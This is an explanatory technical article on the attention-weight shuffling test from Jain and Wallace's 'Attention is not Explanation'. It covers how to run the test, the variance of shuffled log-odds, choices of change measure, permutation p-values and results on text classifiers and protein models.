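# Shuffling attention weights to test whether they matter to a model's predictions

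## What attention weights are and what the test asks

Attention is a neural network component that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average, using weights that the network computes for each input. In a network that processes text, each word gets a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a heat map over the text can show which words received most of the total. Researchers and engineers have long used these heat maps to explain why a model classified a text as it did. Shuffling the weights tests this practice. The tester keeps the trained model and the text fixed, randomly reassigns the existing weights among the words, and measures how much the prediction changes.

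In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran this check mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary. These networks are small and dated by 2026 standards, but they are still the easiest place to start because they have a single attention layer directly before the output, so one can trace a weight to the prediction.

### From words to a prediction

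To process a film review of T words, a model first uses an embedding matrix to turn each word into a vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then turns the sequence of word vectors into a sequence of hidden states h_1, …, h_T, one for each position. The usual encoder in this literature is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text once in each direction and joins the two results at each position. Each hidden state therefore depends on other words as well as the one at its position. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), the source of the attention formula, describes each hidden state as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words near its position.

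The attention layer gives each hidden state a score s_t. A softmax function turns the scores into weights, the weights produce an average, and the output layer turns the average into a prediction:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

c = Σ_t α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here α_t is the attention weight of position t, c is the context vector, θ contains the parameters of the output layer, and σ converts the result to a probability.

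Bahdanau and his co-authors used attention because earlier translation networks packed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. A network with attention, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The same kind of network without attention scored 17.82.

The table shows how attention weights are calculated for a nine-word review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The review appears in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), whose model rated it positive with a score above 0.998. The attention scores in the table are invented, and the weights are calculated from them with the softmax formula and rounded.

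| Position | Word | Score s_t | Weight α_t | Weights after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brilliant | 3 | 0.555 | 0.028 |
| 2 | and | 0 | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 3 | moving | 2 | 0.204 | 0.028 |
| 4 | performances | 1 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| 5 | by | 0 | 0.028 | 0.555 |
| 6 | tom | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 7 | and | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 8 | peter | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 9 | finch | 0 | 0.028 | 0.204 |

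With the original weights, a little over half of the context vector comes from h_1, a fifth from h_3, and the remaining quarter from the other seven states. Before the final squashing, the output layer only multiplies and adds, so θ · c equals Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t). The raw score of the review is therefore the weighted average of the raw scores each hidden state would get on its own. After the shuffle, more than half of the weight in that average falls on h_5, the state at "by". Whether the prediction drops depends on what h_5 contains, which a heat map does not show.

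### One text or two

The scores s_t can be calculated in two ways, and the difference greatly affects what shuffling does. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) separates single-sequence tasks, which have one input text, from pair-sequence tasks, which have two. Sentiment and topic classification are single-sequence tasks. Pair-sequence tasks include question answering, where the inputs are a question and a passage, and natural language inference, where the model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

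With one text, a common form of the score is

s_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

where W, b and v are parameters that the network learns in training. Once training ends, v is the same for every review. It serves as the query, the vector against which the layer scores each position. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, compare it to a fixed question, "what is the informative word", put to every text alike. (They call v a "context vector", a name that elsewhere belongs to the average c.)

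With two texts, an encoding of the second text enters the score:

s_t = v · tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)

The query is now q, typically the last hidden state of a separate encoder run on the question or the hypothesis. One of Jain and Wallace's examples has the passage "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question "Where is Sandra?". If the question were about John instead, the passage's hidden states would stay the same, but q would change, and the weights could change with it. This can't happen in the one-text formula, because the hidden state alone determines the score.

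In translation, the model computes a new set of weights for each output word, using the decoder's state as the query. Transformers also compute weights between the positions of a text, in many layers.

### Why people read the weights as explanations

When Bahdanau and his colleagues introduced the formula, they wrote that a weight reflects the importance of its hidden state for the next step of the translation, and they plotted the weights to show this. In one plot, the network translated "European Economic Area" into French. It put its weight for "zone" on "Area", two words further on, and then moved backwards through the adjectives, matching the words as a bilingual reader would.

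Yang and colleagues applied the idea to classification and claimed that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision. Their figures highlight "delicious" and "amazing" in restaurant reviews. They also plotted the weight on "good" by star rating and found that it was low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating. This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the weight on "good" had any part in producing the rating.

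Researchers still read attention weights as measures of importance in models newer than the early ones. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports that researchers typically do this and that a long debate over the practice continues. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the weights on the sentences of a legal case as a useful but partial explanation of the statutes its model predicts.

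The most usable interpretation of a heat map comes from Serrano and Smith (2019), who treat it in *Is Attention Interpretable?* as a ranking of importance. If position i has more weight than position j, i is supposed to be more important to the output than j. That can be true or false of a given model, however sensible the heat map looks.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reports what actually drove the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

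They also imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the heat maps would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. So users' approval and improved performance are not evidence of faithfulness.

A faithful explanation can also look odd, because a model may solve a task by a method no human would think of, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. The same paper holds that inspecting attention weights without intervening on them cannot establish causality. Shuffling the weights is such an intervention, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the highlighted words make sense. It still provides only indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language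 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

### The premise of the test

The shuffling test assumes, as Jain and Wallace state, that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, different weights should produce a correspondingly different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights are as plausible an explanation as the originals.

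Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review. The model's output was 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale, and the heat map highlighted the word "waste". This does not show that "waste" was largely responsible for the output, because they could construct another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01, and the two words cannot both be the main reason. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

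Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of argument to the more general assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it explains the same input and output in different ways. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs.

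The premise is that if attention weights explain a prediction, changing them should change the prediction. It doesn't follow that the weights are explanatory whenever changing them changes the prediction. *LiDDA* (2025) starts from the same premise as Jain and Wallace in studying a LinkedIn model that divides credit for a customer's conversion among the marketing contacts that came before it. It reports that permuting the weights when running the model had a material effect on performance, and concludes that the weights have "some explainability power". The effect shows that the model's performance depends on how the weights are assigned, but further argument is needed to show that a highly weighted contact deserves credit for the conversion.

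Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the premise itself, on the ground that a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

### Three questions that run together

Much of the disagreement about attention comes from confusing three questions: whether the model needs attention to do the task, whether the specific weights it computes matter to a particular prediction, and whether the inputs with the highest weights are the ones responsible for that prediction.

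To test whether a model needs learned attention weights, researchers can compare it with a uniform baseline, the same model trained with every attention weight fixed at 1/T so that the context vector is a plain average. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this their first test, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Yang and colleagues had already run a version of it. On six collections of reviews and questions, their network was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate with plain averages than with learned weights. They took this gap as proof that attention works, but it also means that a model with no learned attention weights to inspect could be nearly as accurate.

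Shuffling attention weights cannot show whether a model needed to learn them to predict well, because the test doesn't retrain the model. The output layer was trained with the attention layer and may depend on the kind of average that layer supplies. A model could therefore predict badly with shuffled weights even though another model trained on plain averages would have done just as well as the original.

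Shuffling directly tests whether a prediction depends on which weight goes to which position. The model, the text, the hidden states and the set of weights all stay fixed. Only the pairing of weights with positions changes, so any change in the output must come from that. The result applies to one input at a time and can differ from one review to the next.

It is harder to show that a particular weight is responsible for a prediction. Suppose the shuffle in the table turned the film review from positive to negative. "Brilliant" might have lost its weight, or the position of "by" might have gained weight and have a hidden state that happens to push towards the negative. The shuffle alone can't distinguish these causes. An erasure test comes closer to showing responsibility. It sets chosen weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1, and checks whether the decision changes.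 Serrano and Smith tested the ranking implied by the weights by comparing the effect of erasing the top-weighted item with that of erasing a random one.

*CVTA* (2026) follows their method to test a model that predicts irregular time series. On the medical PhysioNet data, erasing the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while erasing the three lowest had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That seems a bit strong, because the test compares only the two ends of the ranking and not the order in between, but it does provide a kind of evidence about responsibility that a shuffle does not.

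Even erasure at the attention layer removes only a hidden state. The encoder has already mixed information from different words by then, so some of what "brilliant" contributed may remain in the hidden states of its neighbours. To measure the effect of the word itself, one has to delete it from the text and run the encoder again, as Jain and Wallace did when they compared attention weights with the effect of leaving out each word in turn.

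## How to run the test on one attention layer

Shuffling attention weights takes less computation than deleting words, because the encoder runs only once per text. Jain and Wallace give the procedure as Algorithm 2 of their paper, and Vashishth and colleagues repeated it on more tasks with the same number of shuffles.

### The procedure

For a single text, the steps are:

1. Run the encoder to get the hidden states h_1, …, h_T. In a pair-sequence task, encode the second text as well to get the query.
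2. Compute the attention weights α_1, …, α_T and store them.
3. Form the context vector, apply the output layer and store the prediction ŷ.
4. Reassign the stored weights to the positions at random.
5. Form a new context vector from the shuffled weights and the old hidden states, and apply the output layer to get a new prediction.
6. Record the total variation distance between the new prediction and ŷ.
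7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there are 100 distances, then take their median.

Step 5 is the easiest to get wrong. Shuffling the words of the text instead of the weights would make the encoder produce new hidden states, and the change in the prediction would mix the effect of the weights with the effect of word order. Jain and Wallace note in a comment at this line of their pseudocode that the hidden states do not change. Random components such as dropout, which switches off parts of a network during training, must also be inactive, or the prediction will change even when the weights don't. The tester can check the setup by passing the original weights through step 5, which should give a distance of exactly zero.

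The total variation distance (TVD) between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities:

TVD(ŷ_1, ŷ_2) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_1i − ŷ_2i|

where i runs over the classes. Suppose a model gives entailment, contradiction and neutral the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and after a shuffle 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the TVD is 0.3. The factor of ½ is there because any probability that one class loses, another gains, and the sum counts it twice. With two classes the TVD is just the change in the probability of either one. Many two-class models output only a single number, the probability of the positive class. The tester then has to write out both classes before applying the formula, since applying it to the single number would halve every result.

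The median of the 100 distances is the text's median output change. Jain and Wallace compute it for every text in a test set and plot it against the largest original attention weight, with a separate colour for each predicted class. The plot needs the largest weight because a small output change can be trivial. If a model spreads its attention almost evenly over a review, every shuffle gives nearly the same weights, so the prediction should barely change. The interesting texts have one large weight and a small median output change. Their heat maps seem to explain the prediction by one or two words, but moving the weight to other words makes little difference to the prediction.

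### What determines the size of the change

In the models that Jain and Wallace describe, the output layer is a single dense layer, and this makes it possible to work out exactly what shuffling does to the log-odds of a prediction. Let r_t = θ · h_t be the raw score of position t, as distinct from its attention score s_t. The raw score measures how strongly the hidden state at that position pushes the prediction towards one class or the other. With two classes, the log-odds of the prediction, log(ŷ / (1 − ŷ)), are

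L = Σ_t α_t r_t

Shuffling puts the α_t in a random order and leaves the r_t alone. So L becomes a sum of products of two lists of numbers, one fixed and one in random order. Statisticians have studied such sums since the 1940s. According to *Concentration inequalities for randomly permuted sums* (2018), Wald and Wolfowitz proved the first limit theorem for them in 1944, and Hoeffding extended the theory in 1951. None of this work concerns attention, but it applies directly once the weights take the place of one list and the raw scores the place of the other. Over all shuffles,

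mean of L = r̄ = (1/T) Σ_t r_t

variance of L = Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² · Σ_t (r_t − r̄)² / (T − 1)

Mathewson gives these formulas for two arbitrary lists in *Moments of Magic Squares* (2026) and credits the variance formula to Wald and Wolfowitz. Han proves Hoeffding's more general version in *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024).

The mean of L is the plain average of the raw scores. Each position is equally likely to receive any of the T weights, which add up to 1, so each raw score gets an average weight of 1/T.

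For the variance, let V = (1/T) Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)², the variance of the weight that a single position receives. The weights at two positions are not independent, since if one position gets the largest weight the other cannot have it. Han gives their correlation as −1/(T − 1). Subtracting r̄ from every raw score lowers L by the same amount under every shuffle, which leaves the variance as it was, so we can assume that the raw scores average zero. Then

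variance of L = V Σ_t r_t² − (V / (T − 1)) Σ_{t≠u} r_t r_u

Because the raw scores now add up to zero, the double sum equals −Σ_t r_t². The variance is therefore V · T/(T − 1) · Σ_t r_t², which is the formula above.

The formula is a product of two sums. One measures how uneven the weights are, and the other measures how much the raw scores differ from each other. If either sum is zero, no shuffle can change the prediction.

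The test measures how far the shuffled predictions lie from the original one, while the variance measures how far they lie from their own mean. The average squared distance between the shuffled log-odds and the original log-odds is the variance plus (L − r̄)², where L is the original log-odds and r̄ is the mean of the shuffled log-odds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, L is at most √(T − 1) standard deviations from r̄, so if the variance is zero, all the shuffled predictions equal the original.

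How much the weights contribute depends on how many positions share them. If one word has all the weight, each shuffle picks a random position and uses its raw score as the log-odds, so the standard deviation of L is the ordinary standard deviation of the raw scores. If k words share the weight equally, each shuffle averages the raw scores of k positions drawn at random. That is the situation of a pollster who draws k people from a population of T, and the variance formula reduces to the one that Han gives for such a sample:

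variance of L = (T − k)/(T k) · Σ_t (r_t − r̄)² / (T − 1)

The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's IMDB data average 179 words. In a review of that length, splitting the weight equally over ten words instead of giving it all to one cuts the standard deviation to about 31% of its former value. For unequal weights, 1/Σ_t α_t² replaces k. The squared weights of the nine-word review in the earlier table sum to 0.36, so those weights are about as concentrated as an even split over 2.8 words.

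It is tempting to treat the shuffled log-odds as normally distributed and to expect 95% of them within two standard deviations of the mean. That is often wrong for attention. Mathewson quotes a condition of Hoeffding's under which such sums approach a normal distribution as the lists get longer. The condition requires that

T · max_t (α_t − 1/T)² · max_t (r_t − r̄)² / [Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² · Σ_t (r_t − r̄)²]

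shrink to zero. When one word has nearly all the weight, its squared deviation makes up nearly the whole of the sum over the weights, and the expression stays at about 1 or above however long the text is. The shuffled log-odds then have roughly the same distribution as the raw scores, which may be lopsided or have two peaks.

With more than two classes, the same formulas hold for the log-odds between any two of them, where r_t is the difference between the two classes' raw scores at position t. If another nonlinear layer comes between the context vector and the output, the log-odds are no longer a weighted average and the formulas hold only approximately, but the seven steps still work the same way.

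### A four-word example

In this invented example, two models give the four words of a text the same attention weights, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so their heat maps are identical. The raw scores are similar in one model (3.2, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.0) and mixed in the other (6, −2, 0 and 0).

Four weights have 24 orderings, but three of the weights are equal, so the outcome depends only on which word gets the 0.7. That leaves four outcomes, and each comes from six orderings.

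| Word with weight 0.7 | Similar scores: log-odds | Probability | Change | Mixed scores: log-odds | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 3.12 | 0.958 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.947 | 0.011 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.953 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.953 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.383 |

The median output change is about 0.005 with similar scores and about 0.383 with mixed scores, roughly 75 times as much. Both models are confident and both put 70% of the weight on the first word. With similar scores, every word would have led to much the same prediction on its own. With mixed scores, the prediction depends on the first word's hidden state, and most shuffles take most of the weight away from it. (Part of the difference comes from the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at probabilities close to 1.)

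We can also check the variance formula against the table. For the mixed scores, the squared deviations of the weights from 0.25 add up to 0.2025 + 3 × 0.0225 = 0.27. The raw scores average 1, and their squared deviations add up to 25 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 36. The formula therefore gives a variance of 0.27 × 36 / 3 = 3.24. The four possible log-odds are 4.0, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 1. Their squared deviations are 9, 3.24, 0.36 and 0.36, which also average 3.24. For the similar scores, the variance is 0.0072.

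### Choosing a measure of change

TVD measures any change in the probabilities, whether or not the model's decision changes. A tester who cares only about decisions can instead count flips, the share of shuffles that change the top class. In the four-word text with mixed scores, the median shuffle lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.599, but the decision is still positive. Only one shuffle in four turns it negative. Conversely, a prediction that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 has flipped with a TVD of only 0.02. Flips matter more to a user who sees only the predicted class, but TVD is more useful for understanding how the model works.

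TVD values are also hard to compare between tasks with very different numbers of classes. In question answering, the classes may be all the names that appear in a news article, and small differences over many names can add up to a fairly large TVD. Jain and Wallace allowed for this in a different experiment, where they searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They set the limit at a TVD of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

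A third option is to shuffle the weights for every text in a test set and measure how much accuracy falls. Vashishth and colleagues report this alongside the median TVD. The drop in accuracy is easy to understand and shows whether shuffling would harm the model in use, but measuring it requires correct labels, and it can hide many changed predictions. Suppose that, in a test set of 1,000 texts, shuffling makes 60 correct predictions wrong and 40 wrong ones correct. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although 10% of the predictions have flipped. Counting flips is therefore a better way to test whether the weights affect individual predictions.

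The median has a similar weakness. Imagine a ten-word text in which one word has all the weight. Nine words, including that one, have a raw score of 3, and the remaining word has a raw score of −5. Nine shuffles in ten leave the prediction unchanged, so the median output change is zero. The tenth moves all the weight to the word with the score of −5, and the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.007. The median accurately describes a typical shuffle, but it doesn't show that the weights cannot matter in this text. Reporting a high percentile or the maximum next to the median would expose such cases, and keeping all 100 distances takes no extra computation. Averaging over texts can hide just as much, so it is a good idea to plot the predicted classes separately, as Jain and Wallace do.

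It also helps to record how much each shuffle changed the weights, because without that measure one can't judge whether the prediction changed "correspondingly". Jain and Wallace use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and has a maximum of about 0.69. They apply it to their adversarial weights, but it works equally well for shuffled ones.

### Padding, short texts and the number of shuffles

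Networks usually process texts in batches, and software pads the shorter texts with dummy positions so that all have the same length. The model gives this padding no attention weight, so the shuffle must leave it out. Otherwise, weight will move onto hidden states that don't represent any text. If a 19-word sentence is in a batch padded to length 50 and the tester shuffles over all 50 positions, the largest weight lands on padding 62% of the time. The prediction may well change a lot, but that change doesn't show whether the weights on the words matter. Markers for the start and end of a text are a harder case because the model may give them weight. Including them is a judgement call, and the tester should state the choice and keep to it in every comparison.

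Very short texts cause a different problem, because a random shuffle of T weights leaves the largest one in place with probability 1/T. That probability is negligible for the hospital discharge summaries in Jain and Wallace's diabetes data, which average 1,858 words. It is about 7% for sentence pairs from the SNLI inference data, which average 14 words, and 12.5% for the simplest of their question-answering tasks, which average 8. For a text of four words it is 25%. With two words, half of all shuffles change nothing, so the median of 100 shuffles may be zero or the full change by chance. Short texts therefore look more stable than they are. The tester can exclude texts below a minimum length, or use only shuffles that move the largest weight. The second option needs to be reported, because the resulting median is no longer comparable with published ones.

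One hundred shuffles are enough for a rough median. If the tester sorts the 100 distances, a 95% confidence interval for the true median runs from about the 40th to the 61st. The share of shuffles that flip the decision is less precise. If the true share is a quarter, the estimate from 100 shuffles has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. These errors matter little in a plot of thousands of texts, but they matter for a claim about a single review.

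The tester has little reason to stop at 100 shuffles. With a linear output layer, the tester can compute the raw scores r_t once per text, and each shuffle then takes only T multiplications per class, so an ordinary laptop can run ten thousand shuffles. For very short texts, it is better to go through all the orderings, as in the four-word example. This soon becomes impossible as texts get longer, since a 19-word sentence has about 1.2 × 10^17 orderings.

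### Uniform and freshly drawn weights

Vashishth and colleagues compare shuffling with two other ways to replace attention weights. In one, they set every weight to 1/T. In the other, they draw a new random number between 0 and 1 for each position and divide by the total so that the weights add to 1. They apply these two methods both during training and to a model already trained with ordinary attention. They shuffle only after training, because their software could not train a network through a shuffling step.

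Setting the weights of a trained model to 1/T is the natural companion to shuffling. By the formula for L, uniform weights give log-odds of exactly r̄, which is also the mean over all shuffles. The tester gets the centre of the shuffled distribution from a single calculation. In the four-word text with mixed scores, uniform weights give a probability of 0.731, a change of 0.251. The median shuffle changes the prediction more, by 0.383, because it doesn't merely take the emphasis off the first word but puts it on another one. (This is not the uniform baseline, which has uniform weights in training too.)

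On long texts, replacing the attention weights with freshly drawn random ones is almost the same test as replacing them with uniform ones. In a 179-word review, the random numbers add up to about 90, so no weight can be much larger than 1/90, or 0.011. Even if the original attention put half its weight on one word, the new weights give something close to a plain average. Vashishth and colleagues' results fit this. When they applied both replacements to trained models with a standard attention layer, the losses in accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on each of their four single-text datasets.

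Shuffling changes only which words get which weights, so the weights stay just as concentrated. Uniform weights remove both the concentration and the placement, so if the prediction changes a lot, either loss could be the cause. Shuffling is therefore the better test of whether it matters which words the heat map highlights, with uniform weights as a comparison.

### From an effect size to a p-value

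A "permutation test" is usually a statistical significance test, in which a researcher shuffles the labels of some data to see whether an observed difference could be due to chance. Jain and Wallace's procedure instead measures an effect size, the typical distance between the original prediction and the predictions made with shuffled attention weights. It gives no p-value and sets no threshold above which a change counts as real.

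An effect size can have a margin of error without a p-value. For each target, the erasure experiment in *CVTA* takes the difference between the squared errors before and after the weights are erased, then repeatedly resamples these pairs to get a confidence interval for the mean difference. A tester could resample each text's median output change in the same way. The interval would show how much the average result depends on which texts are in the test set.

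To get a p-value for one text, the tester needs a quantity that exists for the original weights as well as for each shuffle. The distance from the original won't do, because for the original itself it is always zero. The probability of the correct class works. The tester draws m shuffles, counts the number b that give the correct class at least as high a probability as the original weights do, and computes

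p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A small p-value means that few random placements serve the correct class as well as the model's own placement.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. Under the null hypothesis, the original is one more random draw and is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 values, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles match or beat it is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Many researchers use b/m instead, which rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, it rejects 6 in 101 true null hypotheses, or 5.9%. It can also give a p-value of zero, which makes no sense because the original ordering is one of the possible orderings.

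With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which occurs when the original beats every shuffle. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles. Testing every text in a dataset can require far more. Jain and Wallace's IMDB test set has 4,356 reviews, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value of about 0.00001 for each review, and so more than 87,000 shuffles per review. With the mistaken formula b/m and 100 shuffles, about 43 of the reviews would get a p-value of zero even if the placement of the weights made no difference anywhere, and those zeros would survive any correction.

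For short texts, more shuffles don't help. Suppose positive is the correct class in the four-word example. The original weights give it its highest probability in both models. One shuffle in four puts the 0.7 back on the first word and ties with the original, so among 100 shuffles b will be about 25 and p about 0.26. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact when each draw comes from a different group of equivalent permutations and none comes from the original's group. The 24 orderings of the four weights form only four such groups, so at most three draws are available and p cannot be lower than (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The model with mixed scores could therefore never produce a significant result, even though its median output change is 0.383.

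The same limit applies to longer texts with concentrated attention. If one word has all the weight, there are only T different placements and the p-value cannot be lower than 1/T. For a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that Jain and Wallace used, the minimum is 0.053. In practice the other weights are tiny but not zero, so their order breaks the ties and the computed p-value may well fall below this limit. It then depends on differences in the fifth decimal place of the prediction. It seems best to round the probabilities before counting, so that such shuffles count as ties.

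A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose a long review has raw scores that are all close to 3, with the highest at the word that gets the most weight. The original might beat all 999 shuffles and get a p-value of 0.001, even though no shuffle changes the probability by more than 0.01. A report of the p-value should therefore include the median output change.

The most serious difficulty is the null hypothesis that the weights landed on the words by chance, which is false before the test begins. In the cases that Phipson and Smyth discuss, a biologist compares, say, the activity of a gene in two groups of patients. If the groups don't differ, every assignment of labels to measurements was equally likely. But a model computes each attention weight from the query and the hidden state at that position, so given the text and the trained model, no other placement was possible.

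A small p-value can show only that the positions the attention layer favours have hidden states that push the output layer towards the correct class. This is expected, since training adjusted both layers to make the correct class more probable. Shuffling also assumes that the shuffled items are independent of each other. Phipson and Smyth advise against shuffling genes partly because genes usually aren't independent. Neighbouring hidden states aren't either, because the encoder mixes information between them. So (b + 1)/(m + 1) is better understood as a description of a prediction, such as "The model's own placement did better than 990 of 999 random ones", which can be checked and needs no null hypothesis.

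### Shuffled weights as a chance level in protein models

Researchers also shuffle attention weights for a purpose unrelated to predictions. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied whether attention weights line up with known biology in five transformers trained on protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids. One of their measures was the share of large weights (above 0.3) that connect two amino acids that touch in the folded protein. In one attention head of a model called TapeBert, the share was 44.7%, while only 1.3% of all pairs touch.

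A measure of how well attention weights match the biology needs a chance level, since a search through many heads will find some strong matches by luck. Vig and colleagues first considered a model with random parameters and a model trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced any attention weights above 0.3. They therefore kept the trained model and shuffled the weights that each position gives out, separately in every head. They then recomputed the match with the biology, without passing the shuffled weights back through the model.

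In TapeBert, the head most focused on the amino acid proline directs 98.3% of its large weights to it. After shuffling, the highest figure for any head was 7.6%, against a background frequency of 4.6%. For glutamine, the best head reached 7.1% before shuffling, and the best head after shuffling reached 9.2%. A comparison with the background frequency alone would have made the original head look focused on glutamine, because 7.1% is almost twice the background frequency of 3.8%. Such high values presumably arise by chance when picking the best of 144 heads.

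The null hypothesis is more sensible here than in the p-value version of the prediction test, because the biological labels come from outside the model and the large weights might fall on touching amino acids no more often than random placement would put them there. But even if they fall there more often, the model's predictions may not depend on them. Vig and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their analyses as purely associative and not as an attempt to explain what the model predicts. When a paper reports that it compared attention with shuffled attention, readers should check whether the researchers put the shuffled weights back into the model. If they didn't, the comparison only measures where the weights fall and cannot show that they affect the output.

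## Results on tasks with one input text

In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights of a recurrent text classifier usually changes its predictions very little, even for many texts in which one word has a large weight. The one clear exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes. But when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights across whole test sets, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on film reviews and by 8 to 11 points on Yelp reviews.

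### The classifiers and their data

Jain and Wallace trained a separate network for each of seven datasets, all with two classes.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Test texts | Share positive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 19 | 1,725 | 50% | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 179 | 4,356 | 50% | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | Whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction | 20 | 4,123 | 12% | 0.61 |
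| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 115 | 334 | 55% | 0.94 |
| AG News | Business or world news | 36 | 3,800 | 50% | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Whether a hospital patient has diabetes | 1,858 | 1,614 | 20% | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Chronic or acute anaemia | 2,188 | 1,262 | 64% | 0.92 |

When a task is to choose between two topics or conditions, the first one named counts as positive. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive texts that the network finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last two datasets consist of discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

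The networks were bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, the tanh form of the score given earlier. Jain and Wallace also tried a dot-product score and describe the results as generally comparable.

### Large weights and small changes

Jain and Wallace found many texts with a large top weight but not a large median output change. If the most heavily weighted words were responsible for the predictions, the change should have been large for these texts. They present the results as density plots and don't count the texts, so it is hard to say how many there were.

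For example, in the film review described earlier, "waste" had the highest weight in the heat map and the model's output was 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006, so at least half of the shuffles left it between about 0.004 and 0.016. The decision would have changed only if the output had passed 0.5.

Some of this stability comes from the sigmoid, though. Moving from 0.01 to 0.016 raises the log-odds by almost 0.5, and the same rise would move a prediction of 0.5 to about 0.62. So the shuffles may have noticeably changed the review's raw score, which the sigmoid then reduced to a change of 0.006 in the prediction.

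Wiegreffe and Pinter don't find these results surprising. A two-class network reduces each text to a single number, which it computes from 179 hidden states for an average IMDB review. Many different weightings of 179 raw scores give the same average.

### Positive cases of diabetes

In the diabetes data, shuffling the attention weights greatly changed the predictions for summaries that the network had classified as positive. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words indicate diabetes with high precision, and that the predicted probability drops if those words are missing or get too little weight.

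The formula for the log-odds shows why this would affect only one class. Suppose a summary of 1,858 words names a drug that only diabetics take. The hidden state at that word has a strongly positive raw score and most of the attention weight, while the other hidden states tend to have negative scores. A random shuffle has a 1 in 1,858 chance of returning the large weight to the drug's name, so the model misses the diagnosis after nearly every shuffle. The summary of a patient without diabetes has no such word. Its hidden states all tend to have negative scores, so it makes little difference which of them gets the large weight.

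An experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter fits this account. They trained the network repeatedly from different random starting points and compared the resulting attention weights. For negative diabetes cases, the weights varied a lot between training runs. This would be expected if the prediction in these cases doesn't depend on any particular word, because training would then not consistently favor attention to one.

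Jain and Wallace say that attention weights correlate better with the effect of leaving out each word in the datasets with such telltale words, and they see this as further support for the conjecture. In the diabetes data, however, the mean rank correlation was lower for positive predictions (0.38) than for negative ones (0.44), the opposite of what would be expected if the conjecture were right. This is only weak evidence against it, since a rank correlation over 1,858 words mostly reflects the order of the unimportant ones. A more direct test would be to delete the top-weighted words from the positive summaries and check whether the model still predicts the diagnosis.

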